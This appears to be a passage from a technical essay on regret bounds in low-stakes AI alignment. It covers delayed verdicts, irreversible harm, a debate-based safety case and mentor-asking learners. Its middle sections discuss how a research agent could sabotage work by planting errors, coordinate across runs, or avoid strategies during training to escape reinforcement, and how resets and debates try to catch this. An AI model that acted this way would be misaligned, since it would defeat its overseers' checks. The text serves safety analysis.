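The losses must be convex, but a neural network's losses are not. Christiano argues that if gradient descent cannot find the best network, this hurts aligned and misaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method has to explain anyway why the aligned model is not much harder to find than the misaligned one. He calls the argument heuristic and says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

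The experiments with late labels described earlier only partly fit his account. Networks adapted to a changed stream of images once new labels arrived, but a long delay could sharply lower their accuracy in the meantime. These networks learned from correct labels, whereas a network trained on wrong verdicts has the further problem that a later correction does not cancel the earlier step. Neither result refutes a √T bound, which allows for long stretches of poor performance, but they suggest that the constant in front of it can be large.

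Regret against the best model that training can find also doesn't measure how the assistant compares with the programmers who would otherwise do the work. A company deciding whether to use the assistant would want to know this, since a system could have almost no regret and still do worse than the programmers.

The aligned model also changes over time because it has to match the capability of the system in training, while ordinary regret uses a fixed comparison. Christiano sees two ways around this. Similar methods give regret bounds against the best transformed version of the current model. It would also be enough to compare the system with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he expects that to be harder.

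### Whether the delay multiplies the bound by k or by √k

For convex losses, the theory of late verdicts gives regret of order √((d + 1)T). Since d + 1 = k, this is √(kT), which is much smaller than k√T when k is large. The comparison below assumes ρ = 1 and a million decisions and omits constants. It does not appear in Christiano's argument or in the papers on delay.

| Latency k | k√T | √(kT) | √(kT) as a share of all decisions |
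|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

Total loss over a million decisions cannot exceed a million, so the bound k√T is useless once the latency k reaches 1,000. At a latency of 10,000, k√T is 10 million, while √(kT) still limits the loss to 100,000.

The learning rate accounts for the difference. In the bound of Korotin and colleagues, the delay adds ηdT/4 to the regret of a learner with learning rate η. A rate of about 1/√T, which suits immediate judgments, therefore adds about d√T/4. Lowering the rate to about 1/√(dT) reduces this term to about √(dT)/4, though the slower learning adds a similar amount of regret. Developers who know roughly how long their judgments take can thus tolerate a much longer delay than Christiano's formula suggests. He set k√T as a target without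 claiming that it was the best possible, and a learner with regret of order √(kT) meets it easily.

### Outcomes that take years

Christiano concedes that developers cannot compute the true differences in utility, partly because the best decision may depend on facts they get no feedback about until years later. If the coding assistant recommends a database, the company may not learn for three years whether the database can handle the growth in traffic.

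If the developers wait for the outcome before they train, the latency includes that wait, however often they retrain. For an assistant that is retrained daily (every 50 suggestions) but whose faults are discovered 1,000 suggestions later, the latency is about 1,050. If outcomes take two years, at 250 working days a year, the latency is about 25,000. For a million decisions, √(kT) is then about 158,000, or 16% of the maximum loss. In the 10,000-suggestion run of the earlier examples, no such outcome would arrive before the run ended.

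Christiano's alternative is to weaken the guarantee. The overseer judges each action by its expected utility, given what people know at the time, and the developers train on that judgment immediately. The system then does as well as the aligned model in expectation, though not necessarily in every possible outcome. This brings k back down to the time between rounds of training, but makes the guarantee depend on how well the overseer forecasts.

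As with provisional verdicts, random errors in the forecasts largely cancel, but errors in a consistent direction accumulate. Estimates that are always 0.02 too favourable to one kind of action produce a total error of 20,000 over a million decisions. Christiano says he does not think such issues change the basic picture. That is reasonable if the overseer's forecasts are unbiased, but an overseer who overrates confident recommendations, for example, would mislead the system until the outcomes arrived.

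The developers could also train on the estimate immediately and replace it when the outcome is known. For a learner that keeps running sums, the regret then depends on how wrong the estimates are until they are replaced.

### Actions that change later situations

Ordinary regret ignores the possibility that a different policy would have led to better situations. A stricter measure, policy regret, compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the other policy had made all the decisions from the beginning.

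*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of regret using a choice between "Heaven", which gives high reward forever, and "Hell", which gives low reward forever. By the ordinary measure, a learner that enters Hell has no further regret, since every action there is equally bad. The paper's own measure compares the learner with a mentor who acts separately from the same starting point, and gives a regret of T − 1 over T steps if the mentor goes to Heaven. The paper splits this regret into the cost of the worse situations the learner has brought about and the cost of its worse actions within those situations.

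Christiano's argument covers such effects because U[t] includes everything that follows from an action, but including them makes ρ larger. Suppose one careless rewrite tangles the codebase so that half of all later suggestions are faulty, whoever makes them, compared with 10% otherwise. Over 10,000 suggestions, that decision causes about 4,000 extra faults, so ρ is about 4,000 and the situation is not low-stakes. If the damage lasts for the rest of the run, ρ grows with the length of the run, and neither k√T nor √(kT) gives any protection. The overseer must also count these effects. A reviewer who checks only whether the new code works would give the tangled rewrite a loss of 0.

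When the environment responds to the learner, low regret can be impossible even by the ordinary measure. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games in which a person knows a preference and an AI assistant must infer it from the person's actions. With three possible preferences and only two actions to signal them, some preference is always hard to convey. If nature can choose each round's preference based on what the players have done, it can keep choosing that one. The players then succeed in fewer than half the rounds, while the best fixed way of pairing actions with preferences would have succeeded in two thirds, so any learning algorithm has regret of at least T/6 over T rounds. The paper avoids this by assuming that nature's choices don't depend on the players' actions. That would be a strong assumption for a deployed system, because users, colleagues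 and codebases all change in response to what an assistant does.

### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes argument to an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The paper outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given context. It addresses the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

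The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and it runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. In that time it does work that would take people one to two weeks, then returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the model answers researchers' questions but cannot run code.

The company trains the model by debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge decides who won, and the training software rewards them accordingly. The hope is that honest argument is the winning strategy, so that people can judge work that would be too difficult for them to assess alone. The argument for safety makes four claims:

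1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, meaning that neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

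The third claim relies directly on Christiano's argument. A model might behave well in training and differently afterwards, either because its work has changed or because it was only pretending. The company therefore continues to hold debates about the agent's answers and actions, such as whether an action is the right next step. It evaluates every action and retrains the model every k steps with the same reward as before. A model that started to cheat would be under the same pressure to be honest as it was in training.

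The fourth claim is the low-stakes condition. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors are as harmful as possible, as if the agent had chosen them to do damage. They argue that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to make that many in one run. Say a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and Z is five. The agent makes one error per run on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%.

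These numbers are invented, and they assume independence, which is questionable for an agent that might plan its errors. An error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions over 1,000 such runs. An agent could behave perfectly in 999 runs, make every action in the remaining one bad, and still meet the average. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument fails if the system can coordinate across runs, which is why the company resets the data centre after each one. They also warn that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. Retraining within a run would help if the debates caught the errors, but the remaining errors are, by assumption, the ones the debates miss.

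The company also checks the finished paper before using it. It trains a version of the model to assess papers, holds several debates, and accepts the paper only if every debate ends in a verdict that it is true. If each debate independently missed a false claim 10% of the time, all five in a set of five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But a misleading argument that exploits a weakness shared by all the debates would be as likely to pass all five as to pass one.

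Buhl and colleagues conclude that the case is not strong with current techniques. In particular, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model has explored all the well-rewarded strategies during training, instead of deliberately avoiding some to keep them from being reinforced.

### Where a late human judgment would enter

In this scheme the judge is usually a model that imitates human judges, much like the proxy reward models described earlier. It judges immediately, so k measures only the time between rounds of training. Developers use human judgments to build and test the model.

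The second claim therefore holds only if people make limited systematic errors and the simulation adds only limited errors to theirs. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but worry about errors in a consistent direction, such as a bias that debaters can exploit. They suggest testing judges in trial debates in fields like mathematics, where answers can be checked. But judges who do well there may do worse where answers can't be checked, and nobody yet knows how small the systematic error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

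They also give a regret bound for the whole scheme, of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

Online training can reduce only the first term, because it uses the same reward that produced the errors in the second. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, the terms are 100,000 and 10,000 after a million decisions, and the second becomes larger after 100 million. If the first term were √(kT), as for convex losses, the two would be equal at a million decisions.

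The strategy's four steps are choosing a low-stakes context, training by debate, obtaining guarantees about exploration, and continuing to train during use. None covers a human verdict that arrives late or changes, but such verdicts would be available. For example, if another team fails to replicate a result six months later, the company learns that its debates approved a false claim. It could then look for the argument that misled the judge and retrain the judge on it.

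Correcting the judge's errors could greatly reduce the total harm. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 1% of actions because of one bias, and each of these does at most 1 unit of harm. Uncorrected, the bias could cause 10,000 units of harm over a million decisions. If researchers discover it after 50,000 decisions and correct the judge, the harm is at most 500 units up to that point, plus whatever the agent does before retraining removes the habit. This calculation, which is not from the safety case, assumes that the bias can be found from its results and that the agent does not then learn to exploit a different one. The relevant delay is the time until someone notices the judge's error, which could be months even if k is an hour.

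### Harm that retraining cannot undo

The low-stakes definition excludes irreversible harm by assumption, since ρ limits what any one decision can do. Christiano presents this as a way to split the problem into low-stakes alignment and the prevention of catastrophes. A real deployment is not low-stakes if the AI system can do lasting damage within the latency period, however good its training objective is.

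Buhl and colleagues accept that the third and fourth claims of their safety case fail when stakes are high, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not meet the low-stakes condition. They hope that early advanced systems in careful surroundings will meet it, and that these systems could help with research on safer successors. They also suggest that the agent could propose many actions, have them debated, and take one that passes, so that part of the correction would happen before any harm.

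Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain that a regret bound alone doesn't protect against catastrophe, because a learner with sublinear regret can make any number of mistakes, however costly, as long as its average regret per decision shrinks to zero. They therefore score each decision by the probability that it avoids catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole run without one. The learner never sees the probabilities and can only ask a mentor what to do, with the aim of asking less and less often.

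They show that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor's choice in one situation is always almost as safe in similar situations. In the worst case, the regret of a learner that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions approaches 1, meaning that the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their construction divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help in another.

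Suppose a run has 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and any wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. If the learner asks 1,000 questions, it knows the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest. The risks from its wrong guesses add up to about 11, so its chance of getting through the run safely is roughly 1 in 77,000, even though no single decision is very dangerous.

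The paper does not make this comparison, but the outcome would be very different if an overseer judged every decision afterwards. The learner would make one wrong guess in about half the sections and not repeat it, and the total chance of catastrophe would be about 12%. If each verdict took 10,000 decisions to arrive, that chance would be about 22%. Late verdicts can therefore still protect a system whose individual risks are tiny and spread out, provided the overseer can recognise a 1-in-20,000 risk when nothing has gone wrong. They would come too late to prevent a catastrophe from a single action with a 50% risk.

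### Asking for help before acting

Plaut and colleagues' positive result assumes that the mentor's choice in one situation is almost as safe in nearby ones. That assumption was not enough by itself, so they also assume that the mentor follows one of a known set of policies simple enough for ordinary online learning. Their learner runs a form of exponential weights over these policies and asks the mentor about a random sample of decisions. If the mentor has approved the chosen policy's action in a similar situation, the learner takes that action, and otherwise it asks for help.

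The guarantee holds because exponential weights keep the number of mistakes small and the familiarity check limits the risk from each one. Each mistake adds little risk because the learner errs only close to a situation in which the mentor approved the action. As a result, the total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as the run gets longer.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the method to learners that must also earn reward in a world where some changes cannot be undone. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of decisions, which they believe is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of possible situations. The rates depend heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. For a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms, they are:

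| Features n | Extra chance of catastrophe (2024 method) | Share of decisions that need the mentor (2024 method) | Regret per decision, and share that need the mentor (2025 method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 53% |

With ten features the guarantees are useless at this scale, and a codebase would need many more. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. It suggests starting the learner with existing data so that the mentor does not have to cover every kind of situation. It also says the method is not ready for practical use. The method relies on a perfect measure of similarity, which in practice would mean a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

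In both papers the mentor answers before the learner acts. The reviewer who needs four weeks to discover a fault therefore cannot be the mentor, and a specialist who takes a day can be only if the assistant waits a day. When the assistant asks for help, the delay adds waiting time instead of regret, so asking suits a rare decision, such as whether to delete a database, better than fifty suggestions a day.

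If nobody can answer in time, the learner can decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies a learner that follows a baseline policy but does nothing when an input looks unfamiliar. Its regret is sublinear when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the bound again grows exponentially with the number of features. The bound also depends on how often very unusual inputs appear, and if they became more frequent over time, the distribution would no longer be fixed.

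*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the agent's own pessimism to decide when it should defer to a mentor. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to the mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 99 and the agent normally expects 0.9, this happens once it puts the chance of lasting disaster at about 2%. The mentor needs to know only one safe action and does not have to recognise every dangerous one.

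The agent also sometimes follows a randomly chosen mentor, to learn strategies it would not try by itself. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that its regret against the best of its mentors is sublinear, of order slightly above T^(2/3). They also prove that the agent's own plan never triggers a sufficiently simple unprecedented event before a mentor has. For example, if no mentor has deleted the company's backups, and "deleting the backups" has a short enough description, the agent will not be the first to do it. The result does not cover disasters that take a long description to specify.

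The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and its dependence on mentors fades slowly. Under the schedule in the paper's proof, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that has taken a million steps still has a 1% chance at each step of handing control to a mentor for about 230 steps. Mentors would then make about 70% of the decisions. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the agent look less far ahead, the share is about 19%. Both shares follow from the schedule's formula but do not appear in the paper.
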